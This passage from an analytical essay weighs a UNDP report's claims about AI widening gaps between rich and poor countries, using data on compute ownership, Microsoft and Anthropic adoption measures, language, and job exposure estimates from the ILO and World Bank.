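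Others now use the researchers' names for the three groups. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a "Compute North" with enough infrastructure to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mainly run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. Most of the world's countries, including nearly all of Africa, are in the "desert". The census covered only large public providers, so a country in this group may still have a university cluster or a small local company with AI chips.

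Ownership is even more concentrated than these maps suggest. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of that compute is in data centres outside the United States. The Oxford team counts a country as fully sovereign in compute only if domestic companies run the data centres on its territory. Only the United States, China and a few European countries meet that standard.

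Hosting a data centre does not give a government control over it. Liu and Turobov (2026) argue in *AI supply chain country report* that, across the AI production chain, neither the company's nationality nor the site of the work establishes government control. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Viet Nam hosts four, including a stage of chip assembly and testing. No country controls the entire chain, since even the United States depends on TSMC's factories in Taiwan and on memory chips from South Korea.

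### What a country loses by renting

Countries without much compute can rent it, or pay to use a model that runs in someone else's data centre. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) models trade in AI computing for 85 countries and finds that the cost of producing compute varies by only 12–20% between them, because chips are the largest expense and everyone pays world prices for them. The paper is about countries that hope to export compute, but it also implies that a country would save little by producing its own.

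Renting a model has also become much cheaper. The price of using one about as capable as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens (words or parts of words) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025). This helps people whose needs stay the same more than those who always want the newest model.

When a country rents computing power, its main loss is control. Countries that have the chips can serve their own users first in a shortage, and they can pass laws that bind the companies that run the chips. American and Chinese laws can require companies to hand over data wherever they store it, so a government that persuades an American provider to build locally does not fully escape American jurisdiction. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* adds that a country's AI rules are weak if it has no computing power of its own to fall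 back on, because the provider can disregard them when they matter most.

Countries that rent AI can also lose tax revenue. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Position* that AI companies can book their profits in low-tax countries, and that the places which host chips and models can decide how to tax them. They propose that governments tax tokens where people use AI. At a rate of 10%, a provider that bills a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the customer's government. Countries could then rent AI without giving up the revenue, though Irwin and colleagues concede that the leading AI countries might block such a tax.

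A country that rents compute still keeps most of the benefit of using AI. A hospital in Nepal that reads scans with a model running in Singapore gets the same diagnosis as it would from one running in Kathmandu, if the connection works and the model suits its patients. The country can also train people to adapt models, and it can switch providers if it hasn't tied its systems to one. So the extreme concentration of compute is weaker evidence for UNDP's thesis than it first appears. It is good evidence that profits and political power will go to a few countries, but not that the others will be unable to use AI productively.

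Control can also be partial, as *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) notes, and a country that owns data centres has to supply them with electricity and water. A poor government would probably do better to own only enough compute for its most sensitive systems, such as identity records, and rent the rest.

### Patents and new companies

UNDP also cites two measures of innovation to show how fast parts of Asia are advancing. One is China's share of global AI patents, which it puts at "nearly 70%". This matches the 69.7% in Stanford HAI's 2025 index, which counts only patents that had been granted, as of 2023. In the 2026 index, China's share of patents granted in 2024 is 74.2%, against 12.1% for the United States.

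Patent counts are a weak measure of useful invention because standards differ between countries. One check is how often later patents cite earlier ones. American patents get over half of all citations, but inventors tend to cite patents from their own country, and researchers disagree about what the citations show. China's strength in research is clearer from scientific papers. Of the 100 most cited AI publications of 2024, 46 had an author in the United States and 41 had one in China.

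China's rise also complicates UNDP's argument. China is one of the two leading countries in AI, though its income per person is only about a third of the American level. It has advantages that few poor countries could copy, above all its size, but it shows that a country can lead in AI without being rich on average.

UNDP also reports over 3,100 "newly funded" AI companies in six economies. This is apparently a twelve-year total, since the 2025 index's figures for 2013 to 2024 add up to 3,114: 1,605 in China, 434 in India, 388 in Japan, 270 in South Korea, 239 in Singapore and 178 in Australia. In 2024 alone, the six had 328. Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026) explains that the data provider found the companies by keyword search and counted those that had raised more than $1.5 million.

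The number six may not mean much either, because Stanford HAI's chart lists only the world's top fifteen countries, six of which are in Asia and the Pacific. Indonesia or Viet Nam could have dozens of such companies and not appear. Innovation in the region is probably very uneven, but the figure doesn't show that it is confined to six economies.

The United States had 6,956 newly funded AI companies over the same twelve years, more than twice the six countries' combined total. The gap has since grown. Fortune (2026) reports 1,953 new American companies in 2025, over ten times as many as in any other country, and $285.9 billion of private investment against China's $12.4 billion. The investment figures exclude state funding, which is important in China but unlikely to account for a gap of that size.

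### Access to the strongest models

Nearly all the companies that make the most capable models are American or Chinese. If one of them withholds its best model, or offers it only to selected customers, people in most countries have no domestic alternative. Such limits would probably favour users in the company's own country, where its staff, its government and many of its closest partners are. This is an inference from the companies' locations, not a measured effect. However, a delay for all outside customers would affect Germany and Ghana alike.

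The limits that clearly differ by country are those on chips. American export controls restrict what Nvidia and its competitors may sell to China, and the smuggling that Epoch AI describes shows how much Chinese buyers want the restricted chips. Chinese companies have still made strong models, many of which they release with open weights. Anyone can download such a model, adapt it and run it on their own or rented machines, and the developer cannot later take it back. By 2025 Chinese models, especially Alibaba's Qwen, had overtaken Meta's Llama and led in downloads and adoption, according to Science|Business' *State of AI 2025*.

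Open models still need compute, but some need surprisingly little. Stanford HAI cites Olmo 3.1 Think, an American open model that performs about as well on several tests as Grok 4, a 2025 model nearly ninety times its size. A model that small can run on a single server. If a ministry in a poor country uses an open model, it is much harder for a foreign company or government to cut off its access altogether. The ministry would still need a reliable power supply and staff who can maintain the system.

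## How unequally countries use AI

Schellekens and his colleagues write in their summary of the UNDP report that AI gained 1.2 billion users in three years, and that nearly 70% of them live in developing countries. But they also report that about two in three people use AI in some rich economies, compared with about 5% in many poor ones.

Both can be true because most people live in developing countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North (the rich industrial countries) used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. Its world rate of 17.8% implies that about 80% of working-age people live in the South. Out of every 1,000 working-age people, then, about 200 live in the North, of whom 55 use AI, and 800 live in the South, of whom 123 use it. The South therefore has 69%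 of all users. If people there used AI at the same rate as people in the North, the South would have 80%.

The figure of 1.2 billion probably comes from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, which gives it as the number of people who have used AI tools. It is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own rates. The rate for the first half of 2025 was 15.1%, which is only about 800 million of the world's roughly 5.3 billion people aged 15 to 64. The larger number may include everyone who ever tried a chatbot. Applying the 15% rate to the whole world population, including children, also gives about 1.2 billion.

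The highest and lowest rates of AI use that UNDP cites apply to only a few countries. In the first half of 2025, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore were the only economies where more than half of working-age people used AI. The countries with rates near 5% were Cambodia, Afghanistan, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan, of which the World Bank classes only Afghanistan as low-income. Most of the poorest African countries had rates between 6% and 9%.

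### How Microsoft counts users

Microsoft starts from records of the websites that people visit on Windows computers and scales them up to each country's population aged 15 to 64. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, give the formula:

AI users (%) = Windows users who use AI (%) × people with a computer or tablet (%) × adjustment for phones

For the first term, they look for visits to 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. Where unusually many people decline to share their data, as in parts of Europe, they mix the country's rate with the world average. For the second, they compare the number of computers per person across countries and put the results on a scale that starts at 10%. For the third, they assume people split their AI use between phones and computers as they do the rest of their browsing.

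In poor countries, the estimates depend heavily on these assumptions. Suppose a country has the fewest computers per person in the world, and 30% of its Windows users visit AI sites. The formula applies its minimum of 10% of people having a computer, so 3% use AI on one. If people browse twice as much on phones as on computers, another 6% use AI on a phone. After a small deduction for people who do both, the estimate is 8.8%. Without the 10% minimum, it could be close to zero.

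Many of the African figures are also regional averages, because Misra and colleagues had enough data for separate estimates in only 111 of 147 economies. Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, shares one figure with 11 other countries, and Ethiopia shares one with seven. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) repeats Microsoft's warning that the estimates for Russia, Iran and parts of China are especially uncertain. The series probably shows changes over time more reliably than levels, since most of its assumptions stay the same from one period to the next.

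### The gap and the ratio

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) gives the rates for both halves of 2025. The latest edition covers the second quarter of 2026 and came out on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports that edition's main figures.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
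|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft concludes that the divide is widening, and reports that AI use grew more than twice as fast in the North as in the South in early 2026. This is true in percentage points, since the North's rate rose by 2.8 points and the South's by 1.3. Relative to its starting level, the North's rate grew by 11% and the South's by 9%. Between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the gap grew by two percentage points, but the ratio of the North's rate to the South's hardly changed.

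Both measures are valid. The gap in percentage points shows how many more people in every hundred use AI in the North than in the South, and it is the relevant measure if each user gains about the same amount. The ratio is a better test of convergence, and it shows that countries in the South have not been catching up but have barely fallen further behind.

### Delay or divergence

The use of a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off once most people who want the technology have it. If two groups of countries follow the same curve and one starts later, the gap in use between them widens for years and then closes, even though the later group is always the same number of years behind.

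In the example below, the leading group's rate of use is 80% ÷ (1 + e^(−0.5 × (year − 6))), which levels off at 80%. The other group follows the same curve two years later.

| Year | Leading group | Following group | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 3.8% | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 21.5% | 9.5% | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 40.0% | 21.5% | 18.5 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 58.5% | 40.0% | 18.5 | 1.5 |
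| 10 | 70.5% | 58.5% | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 76.2% | 70.5% | 5.7 | 1.1 |

The gap widens until year 7. The widening gap that Microsoft reports could therefore come from a simple delay, so on its own it is weak evidence of divergence.

In the example the ratio falls throughout, but in Microsoft's data it hasn't fallen. If the South had followed the North along one S-curve at a constant delay since early 2025, with use eventually approaching 100%, its rate would have reached about 17.0% in the second quarter of 2026 and the ratio would have dropped to about 1.7. The actual rate was 16.2%, so the South is doing slightly worse than a constant delay would predict.

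China could account for most of that shortfall. It has nearly a quarter of the South's working-age people, and by Microsoft's estimate its rate of AI use rose by only one percentage point between early 2025 and early 2026, while India's rose by 3.4. If China had gained as much as India, the South's rate would be about half a point higher. But the Chinese figure is among the least reliable. Misra and colleagues' published list of services includes DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, but not Kimi or ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in China. They found that Chinese use more than doubled to 20% after DeepSeek released a new model in January 2025, yet Microsoft's figure for the second half of that year is 16.3%. Some people may have stopped using AI or moved to apps that Microsoft doesn't count.

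To find out whether countries are diverging, researchers would have to compare them at the same level of use rather than on the same date. If the South takes longer than the North did to go from, say, 23% to 30%, the delay is getting longer. If use in the South levels off well below the North's ceiling, the gap is permanent. Researchers can't test either possibility yet, because the North had already reached 22.9% when the series began and the South, at its recent pace, won't reach that level until 2028, over three years later.

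Some individual countries can be compared sooner. Japan's adoption rate rose from 16.7% in the first half of 2025 to 24.7% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same Microsoft data. India had reached 17.6% by early 2026. If India takes much more than a year to reach 25%, its lag behind Japan will be growing in years as well as in percentage points.

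### Who is online

Much of the difference in AI use between North and South comes from internet access. According to Microsoft, 90.1% of people in the North are online, compared with 65.7% in the South. Dividing the rates of AI use by these figures gives about 31 AI users for every 100 people online in the North and 23 in the South. This lowers the ratio of Northern to Southern use from 1.79 to 1.30, so in proportional terms access explains a little over half of the difference. The calculation is rough because the internet figures cover all ages, while the AI figures cover only people of working age.

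Misra and colleagues argue that the main barrier in the least connected countries is access, not lack of demand. In the 15 economies with the lowest internet use, among those with their own estimates, only 9% of working-age people used AI. Among people online, the rate was 23%, compared with 20% in the other countries. It was 34% in Zambia and 33% in Pakistan.

These numbers show demand, but they aren't a forecast of what will happen when everyone else gets a connection. People already online in Zambia are probably richer, younger and better educated than those who are not, and Misra and colleagues say that people who come online later may have weaker digital skills. The method also produces some implausible results for connected people. Burundi's rate comes out at 55%, close to Singapore's, because Misra and colleagues divided an average for all of East Africa by Burundi's very low internet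 use.

Income predicts AI use well, but not perfectly. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between countries' average income and AI use (1 would mean identical rankings). But 29.7% of working-age people in Jordan used AI in early 2026, almost as many as in Germany, where average income is about twelve times as high. Viet Nam and South Africa had higher rates than Japan, and the United States, which builds most of the leading models, ranked 21st. These exceptions fit poorly with the part of UNDP's argument that relies on countries' general preparedness, although usage rates don't measure what people gain from AI.

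### How much people use AI, and for what

In Microsoft's rates, someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe counts the same as a programmer who uses it all day. If users in richer countries use AI more often, the rates understate the gap in use between countries. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) cites an estimate by Liu and Wang that low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024, far below their share of the world's population.

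Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, measures conversations instead of people. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, sampled a million of them from August 2025 and calculated a usage index for each country:

index = country's share of Claude use / its share of the working-age population

On Anthropic's index of Claude use, a country scores 1 if it uses Claude as much as expected for its population. Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.6 and the United States 3.6, while Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. The index is relative, so if use doubled everywhere, no country's score would change. These scores are from mid-2025, and Anthropic continued the series with *Economic Primitives* in January 2026.

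Singapore's score is 23 times Nigeria's, whereas its adoption rate in Microsoft's data for early 2025 was about seven times Nigeria's. Part of the difference may be that people who use AI in Singapore do so more often than those in Nigeria. But Claude is only one product and is especially popular with programmers, so its use may be more concentrated in rich countries than chatbot use in general.

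Even Claude use is less unequal than income. Appel and colleagues found that countries with 1% higher GDP per working-age person had 0.7% higher use. A country ten times as rich as another would therefore use Claude about five times as much per person. In Microsoft's data, Singapore's rate of AI use is about ten times Afghanistan's, while its income is roughly two hundred times as high. Whether AI widens income gaps depends on how much rich and poor countries each gain from using it, and a richer country could gain more from the same amount of use.

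Appel and colleagues also looked at how people work with Claude. They call it automation when a user hands over a whole task, and augmentation when the user learns from Claude, works through a task with it or asks it to check something. Users in countries with low scores on the index automated more, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in their tasks. For each extra point on the index, the share of automated conversations was about three percentage points lower.

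Other findings in the same report suggest that people in poorer countries don't use AI less well just because they delegate more, though they may learn less by doing so. Companies that build Claude into their own software automate in 77% of cases, compared with about half for users of the chatbot. Across all users, the share of conversations in which people handed over a task with little discussion rose from 27% to 39% in eight months. Delegation could equally mean that people trust the tool and know what they want from it. Appel and colleagues leave open why delegation differs between countries, but suggest that culture, the local economy or the habits of early adopters may play a part.

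Daepp and Slaughter studied what people use AI for rather than how they work with it. They sampled up to 250 regular users of Microsoft's free chatbot, then called Bing Copilot, in each of 227 countries and territories between April and September 2024. The sample included about 55,000 people and 687,000 conversations. An AI classifier sorted each conversation into schoolwork, paid work, household tasks, personal care or leisure, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of two human reviewers.

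Schoolwork was the most common main purpose of AI use in two-thirds of countries. It was more common in poorer countries, while leisure was more common in richer ones. Early research on the internet found the reverse among social groups, with less advantaged people spending more of their time online on entertainment. If the use of AI for schoolwork reflects real learning, it could raise incomes in poorer countries later. But the category also includes pupils who get the chatbot to do their homework.

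Daepp and Slaughter offer less hopeful explanations too. Students may be the first to adopt AI everywhere, and poorer countries may have been at an earlier stage of adoption in 2024. Or office workers in rich countries may have been paying for ChatGPT, leaving mostly other users on the free service. The comparison with Claude makes the second explanation more plausible. Over half of Claude use in India is for coding, against about a third worldwide. Indians would therefore seem to use AI mainly for programming in one company's data and might seem to use it mainly for schoolwork in another's, so neither dataset can show how a whole country uses AI.

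### Language

People who speak a language that AI handles badly can switch to another language or stop using it. Daepp and Slaughter found signs of both. In Asia and Africa, the share of the chatbot's users who wrote mainly in English was higher than the estimated share of English speakers in the population. In Europe and the Americas, it was lower.

They also compared how often people used each language with how well 15 AI models performed in it on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. When models scored below about 65% in a language, people rarely used it, and above that, use tended to rise with the score. Scores averaged 64.6% for European and American languages, 58.1% for Asian and Pacific ones and 41.3% for African ones. This fits the idea that people use a model in their own language only once it is good enough, but the same pattern could arise if speakers of higher-scoring languages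 are richer and have better internet access. A separate Microsoft study, which Daepp and Slaughter cite, tried to allow for this. It found that in countries where most people speak languages that are scarce online, adoption was about 20% lower than income, internet access and demography would predict.

Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and AI use then rose in parts of Asia. On South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100, according to Microsoft. South Korea's AI adoption rate rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later. On a common test of knowledge, GPT-3.5 scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English, and GPT-4o scored 9 points lower. On a harder test, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. Twelve of the fifteen economies where AI use grew fastest between early 2025 and early 2026 are in Asia, including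 Thailand, Mongolia and Laos.

Language was probably one cause among several. South Korea's government was also promoting AI in schools and public services at the time, and millions of Koreans first tried ChatGPT in April 2025 to make pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. Some of the high growth rates also represent small increases in the share of people using AI. Use in Laos grew by 31%, but only from 6.0% to 7.8% of working-age people.

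Better AI performance in Asian languages has not necessarily narrowed the gap between rich and poor countries. South Korea and Japan count as Global North countries, so rapid growth in AI use there has helped to widen the gap. The same improvement in Hausa or Khmer would do more for equality, but companies have much less text in these languages to train models on. Cambodia, where most people speak Khmer, still had the lowest rate of AI use in Microsoft's table in early 2026, at 5.7%.

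### From use to benefit

Company data probably miss more AI use in poor countries than in rich ones. If a family or a class shares one computer, website records may count them as a single user. People may also use AI inside a messaging app or run a downloaded model offline, and neither is recorded as a visit to an AI website. But the 10% floor in Microsoft's formula raises the estimates for countries with few computers, so it isn't clear whether the published rates for the poorest countries are too low or too high. Household surveys that asked the same questions in every country would settle this better than more data from any one company.

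People can also benefit from AI without using it themselves. UNDP reports that lenders in Mongolia using AI credit scoring have made over $70 million in small loans to nearly 4,000 businesses. The owners may never have used a chatbot, in which case none of these adoption figures would include them.

Using AI also doesn't guarantee a benefit. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reports that countries differ sharply in how well they turn access to AI into productivity, jobs and better public services. The obstacles it names include weak management and institutions, as well as inadequate electricity and skills. For example, if AI helps a clerk draft a permit in five minutes instead of an hour, the applicant gains little if the permit then waits three weeks for a signature.

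The gains from using AI can also go to another country. When an Indian programmer uses Claude to finish a job for an American client in half the time, the conversation counts towards India's score. If competition then forces the programmer to halve the price, most of the benefit goes to the client.

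## Which countries stand to be harmed

UNDP's fourth premise is that AI will do more harm in poorer countries because they have less protection. The most direct evidence on jobs suggests the opposite, because AI can take over a larger share of the work in rich countries. The premise could still be true for jobs if losing one does much more damage in a poor country, or if foreign employers' use of AI affects workers there. It is better supported for harms outside work, such as welfare systems that wrongly turn people away.

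### How researchers measure exposure

A job's exposure is how far AI could do or change its tasks. One set of exposure scores comes from *Generative AI and jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025), a study for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. The researchers used Polish data that divide occupations into 29,753 tasks. They asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 of these tasks, and experts then reviewed the answers. The researchers used a model trained on the results to score the other tasks, then averaged the task scores for each occupation.

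Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, combined these scores with employment data for 141 countries:

country's exposure = sum over all occupations of (share of workers in the occupation × the occupation's score)

Suppose 60% of a rich country's workers have office jobs that score 0.5, and the other 40% have manual jobs that score 0.15. The country's exposure is 0.36. A poor country with 10% of its workers in office jobs and the rest in manual jobs scores 0.185. That is about half the rich country's score, although its share of office workers is only a sixth as large, because manual jobs such as farm work also add to the average.

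| Country | Exposure score | Managers, professionals, technicians and clerks, as a share of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.368 | 73.8% |
| United States | 0.323 | 61% |
| India | 0.217 | 14% |
| Mozambique | 0.162 | 5% |
| Burundi | 0.144 | 3.1% |

Burundi has the lowest AI exposure score, and about 69% of that score comes from subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers, whose work is barely exposed to AI. The gaps between countries are therefore wider in studies that count only clearly exposed jobs. Gmyrek and colleagues found that 34% of jobs in high-income countries have some exposure, compared with 11% in low-income countries.

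The country scores mostly reflect the share of workers in office jobs, which accounts for 91% of the variation between countries. Murugan and colleagues also found that the scores predict how much a country uses AI, but add almost nothing once income and the share of office workers are known. Their ranking hardly changed when they replaced the Polish ratings with two other sets of occupation scores, but it depends on the assumption that an accountant in Nairobi does the same tasks as one in New York. China has no score because the ILO lacks sufficiently detailed data on its occupations.

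### From exposure to job loss

A high exposure score means that AI could save time on a job. Whether the job then disappears depends on how much demand for the work grows. Murugan and colleagues cite a study of a large call centre in which AI helped agents resolve 15% more problems an hour. At that rate, 870 agents can handle the calls that used to take 1,000. The other 130 keep their jobs only if calls rise by 15%, which is unlikely, since few people ring their bank more often when calls become cheaper to answer. Demand for software might grow much more as it gets cheaper, so programmers could keep their jobs despite being highly exposed.

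The effect on workers also depends on which tasks are left. If AI takes over the difficult part of a job, more people can do the rest, so employment may rise while pay falls. If it takes over the routine part, the remaining workers may be fewer but more expert. An average score can't distinguish these cases. It can also hide a bottleneck, such as a task only a person can do that holds up all the others.

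The ILO expects generative AI to change more jobs than it eliminates, because most occupations include tasks that need a person (UN News, *AI threatens one in four jobs*, 2025). AI has improved a great deal since the ILO made that judgement in May 2025, so its exposure scores are probably now too low, especially for office work.

### Where the jobs at risk are

According to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), generative AI puts 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries. It could make workers meaningfully more productive in 18.7% of jobs in high-income countries and 16.2% in low- and middle-income countries. Developing countries therefore have 3.6 jobs that AI could improve for every job at risk, while rich countries have 1.3.

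These are estimates of what could happen, but hiring data show a similar pattern. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* describes a study of online job advertisements in 84 economies from 2021 to 2025. After the release of ChatGPT, advertisements for jobs that AI can easily replace fell sharply in high-income countries. In the other economies, the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The World Bank warns that such data don't fully represent poorer countries, where employers fill many jobs without advertising online. But online advertisements are mostly for the kind of office work that AI affects first, so any large losses should have started to appear in these data.

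In South Asia, generative AI cut monthly job listings by about 20% in the white-collar occupations that are most exposed to it and where it can readily replace workers. In China, losses were heaviest among entry-level jobs, well-paid positions and highly educated workers, particularly in larger and richer cities.

Such losses can matter even when few jobs are involved. In Kenya, highly exposed services such as finance and information technology provided only 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019. A country that loses these jobs loses some of the few good jobs it was creating. Some countries in the Middle East and North Africa have a related problem, because youth unemployment is above 25% and many of the unemployed are educated.

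Poor countries' low exposure may also be temporary. The World Bank modelled a scenario in which 10% of the occupations still unexposed to AI become exposed each year, as machines become able to do manual work. By 2035, more than half of employment in low- and middle-income countries would be exposed, compared with about a quarter if the annual rate were 2.5%. In the faster scenario, factory and farm workers would face the pressure that office workers face now, and low wages would be less of an advantage. UNDP's premise is therefore more plausible if robots become capable of manual work than it is with today's chatbots and software agents.

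### Whether weaker protection reverses the result

UNDP can reply that the number of jobs at risk is only part of the harm:

harm = share of jobs at risk × share of those that disappear × average loss per lost job

On the World Bank's figures, the share of jobs at risk is about 3.2 times as large in rich countries as in poor ones. If the same fraction of those jobs disappears everywhere, the total harm is greater in poor countries only if workers who lose their jobs there lose at least 3.2 times as large a share of their income. For example, if a worker in a rich country loses 20% of a year's income after unemployment benefit and a new job, a worker in a poor country would have to lose more than 63%. That could easily happen to someone who gets no benefit and is out of work for eight months. But the study of job advertisements suggests that a smaller share of the jobs at risk has disappeared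 in poorer countries so far, which would raise the income loss required.

There is good evidence that protection is weak. The UN's economic and social department (UN DESA, 2025) reports that most workers in low- and middle-income countries are informally employed, with lower pay and very little social protection. *Social Outlook 2022*, from the UN's regional commission ESCAP, reports that about 1.4 billion workers in Asia and the Pacific are outside the schemes that pay benefits in return for contributions. Schellekens and his colleagues put informal employment at 88% of jobs in India and almost 60% in Indonesia.

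However, most workers without protection don't have jobs that are exposed to AI. Informal workers tend to farm, build, cook or sell things, while the typical exposed worker is a bank clerk or call centre agent. If 88% of India's jobs are informal and 14% are white-collar, as few as 2% of all workers could be in both groups. Many Indian office workers probably are informal, but the national rate doesn't show how many, so it is little help in predicting what would happen to workers whose jobs AI threatens.

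Schellekens also showed a chart of World Values Survey data on how many people worry about losing their jobs. The interviews took place between 2017 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT. UN DESA used the same wave of the survey and notes that only one of the 65 countries and territories covered is low-income. The data are evidence of general insecurity, but not of harm from AI or of conditions in the poorest countries.

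A joint ILO and World Bank study of 135 countries offers better support for UNDP. According to the ILO's summary, disruption in developing countries may arrive before the gains in productivity, because of gaps in digital access and differences in how people do their work. This could happen if the jobs that AI can replace are already done on computers, while many of the jobs it could improve are not. For example, a bank can already replace its online support staff with AI, while a rural teacher without an internet connection can't use an AI tutor.

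Based on the World Bank's shares, lack of access would have to block about 72% of the potential improvements in developing countries for the jobs at risk to outnumber those that AI actually improves. That is possible in the least connected countries but unlikely in Brazil or Thailand. To settle the question, researchers would need to follow workers who lost their jobs to AI in both rich and poor countries and compare their incomes over several years. Until then, it is reasonable to think that each lost job hurts more in a poor country, but not that poor countries suffer more in total.

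### Women, young workers and employers

UNDP counts 4.7% of women's jobs and 2.4% of men's as highly exposed to AI. These figures are better founded than Schellekens's phrase "a recent sample" suggests. They match the global estimates of Gmyrek and colleagues, and according to eTrade for all, a UN-led trade partnership, the ILO applied its exposure scores to labour force surveys from more than 140 countries.

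The difference in rates overstates the difference in numbers, because fewer women than men have paid work. Firstpost converts the percentages into roughly 65 million women's jobs and 51 million men's. The gap in rates is also widest in rich countries, where 9.6% of women's jobs are in the most exposed group, compared with 3.5% of men's. That weighs against UNDP's conclusion about inequality between countries.

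Murugan and colleagues found that women were more exposed than men on average in 126 of the 138 countries with suitable data. In the Philippines, where many women work in offices and shops, women score 0.296 and men score 0.221. In India and Pakistan, where many women work on farms or in household businesses, men score higher. Schellekens writes in a slide heading that women face greater exposure than men "across Asia and the Pacific". By this measure, that is wrong for two of the region's most populous countries.

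UNDP reports that employment fell by about 5% among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations. This figure comes from a study of US payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. In August 2025 they reported that employment in this group had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for shocks that affected whole firms. They revised the paper that November. Murugan and colleagues cite it and a 2026 study by Lee Tucker, which uses other US employment data, as evidence that AI has reduced employment.

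The main objection is that young programmers would have been hurt even without ChatGPT, because US interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and technology companies cut back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. In October 2025, Yale University's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption of the US labour market as a whole. Both results could be correct, since young people in highly exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. The World Bank similarly calls the evidence on total employment in advanced economies inconclusive, but notes several studies that found losses among entry-level graduates, programmers and clerks.

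Schellekens thinks the pattern holds outside the United States too, and the decline in entry-level advertisements in China gives him some support.

UNDP's figures for employers contradict each other. According to the text of the report's landing page, 75% of surveyed firms expect job losses alongside new roles, but according to an infographic description on the same page, one in four firms face losses. The numbers match a 2023 World Economic Forum survey, in which nearly 75% of companies expected to adopt AI, 50% expected it to create jobs and 25% expected job losses. If that is the source, one in four is the right figure, and UNDP's text mistook the share of companies that expected to adopt AI for the share that expected job losses. Firms in the World Bank's more recent survey expect AI to increase employment on the whole.

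### Exported services and online gig work

National exposure scores don't show who a worker's customers are. A call-centre agent in Manila gets the same score as one in Ohio, but the Manila agent's job may depend on a decision by an American bank, and the Philippine government can't tax what the bank saves.

Outsourced business services employ about 1.3 million people in the Philippines, roughly 3% of the workforce. Losing many of those jobs would seriously hurt the cities that have them and the country's export earnings, but most Filipinos work in other industries. The World Bank also sees risks for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, which have become regional centres for exported services.

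Evidence from South Asia suggests that foreign ties increase the risk. The World Bank compared hiring at about 196,000 firms before and after the release of ChatGPT. Job advertisements fell by 1.6% for a firm with fairly high exposure to AI (the upper quartile) relative to one with fairly low exposure (the lower quartile). The effect was larger among firms with international connections and smaller among purely local ones. Multinationals can more easily move work between countries or automate it, and local firms have adopted AI more slowly.

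Among studies of offshoring as a whole, some find that AI has increased the services that companies buy from developing countries, some find no effect, and some find losses. AI could increase offshoring because it helps inexperienced call-center agents most, or because translation software lets workers serve customers whose language they don't speak. These effects may not last if AI becomes good enough to handle most calls alone, since companies would then save more by replacing the agents than by moving the jobs abroad.

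The country examples are also inconsistent. Schellekens names Viet Nam and the Philippines as countries facing job losses they can't afford to cushion. But Viet Nam exports mainly manufactured goods, and the World Bank counts it among the countries whose export jobs are least exposed to AI. The World Bank lists Egypt both among the countries where job losses could be substantial and among those where employment is more likely to grow as exports expand. Egypt could lose jobs in call centres and gain them elsewhere, but the lists show how little anyone can yet predict for a particular country.

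Online gig workers are probably more vulnerable than call-centre staff. They sell small pieces of work, such as translating a page or designing a logo, to clients who are often abroad. A client can switch to a chatbot without dismissing anyone or paying compensation, and the workers usually have no unemployment insurance. Schellekens expects AI to be both "partner and rival" to them. There is already some evidence of the rivalry, because the offshoring studies that find losses looked at online platforms of this kind. UNDP also expects new work labelling data for AI companies. It describes this work as high-value, but much of it is repetitive and poorly paid.

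### Remittances

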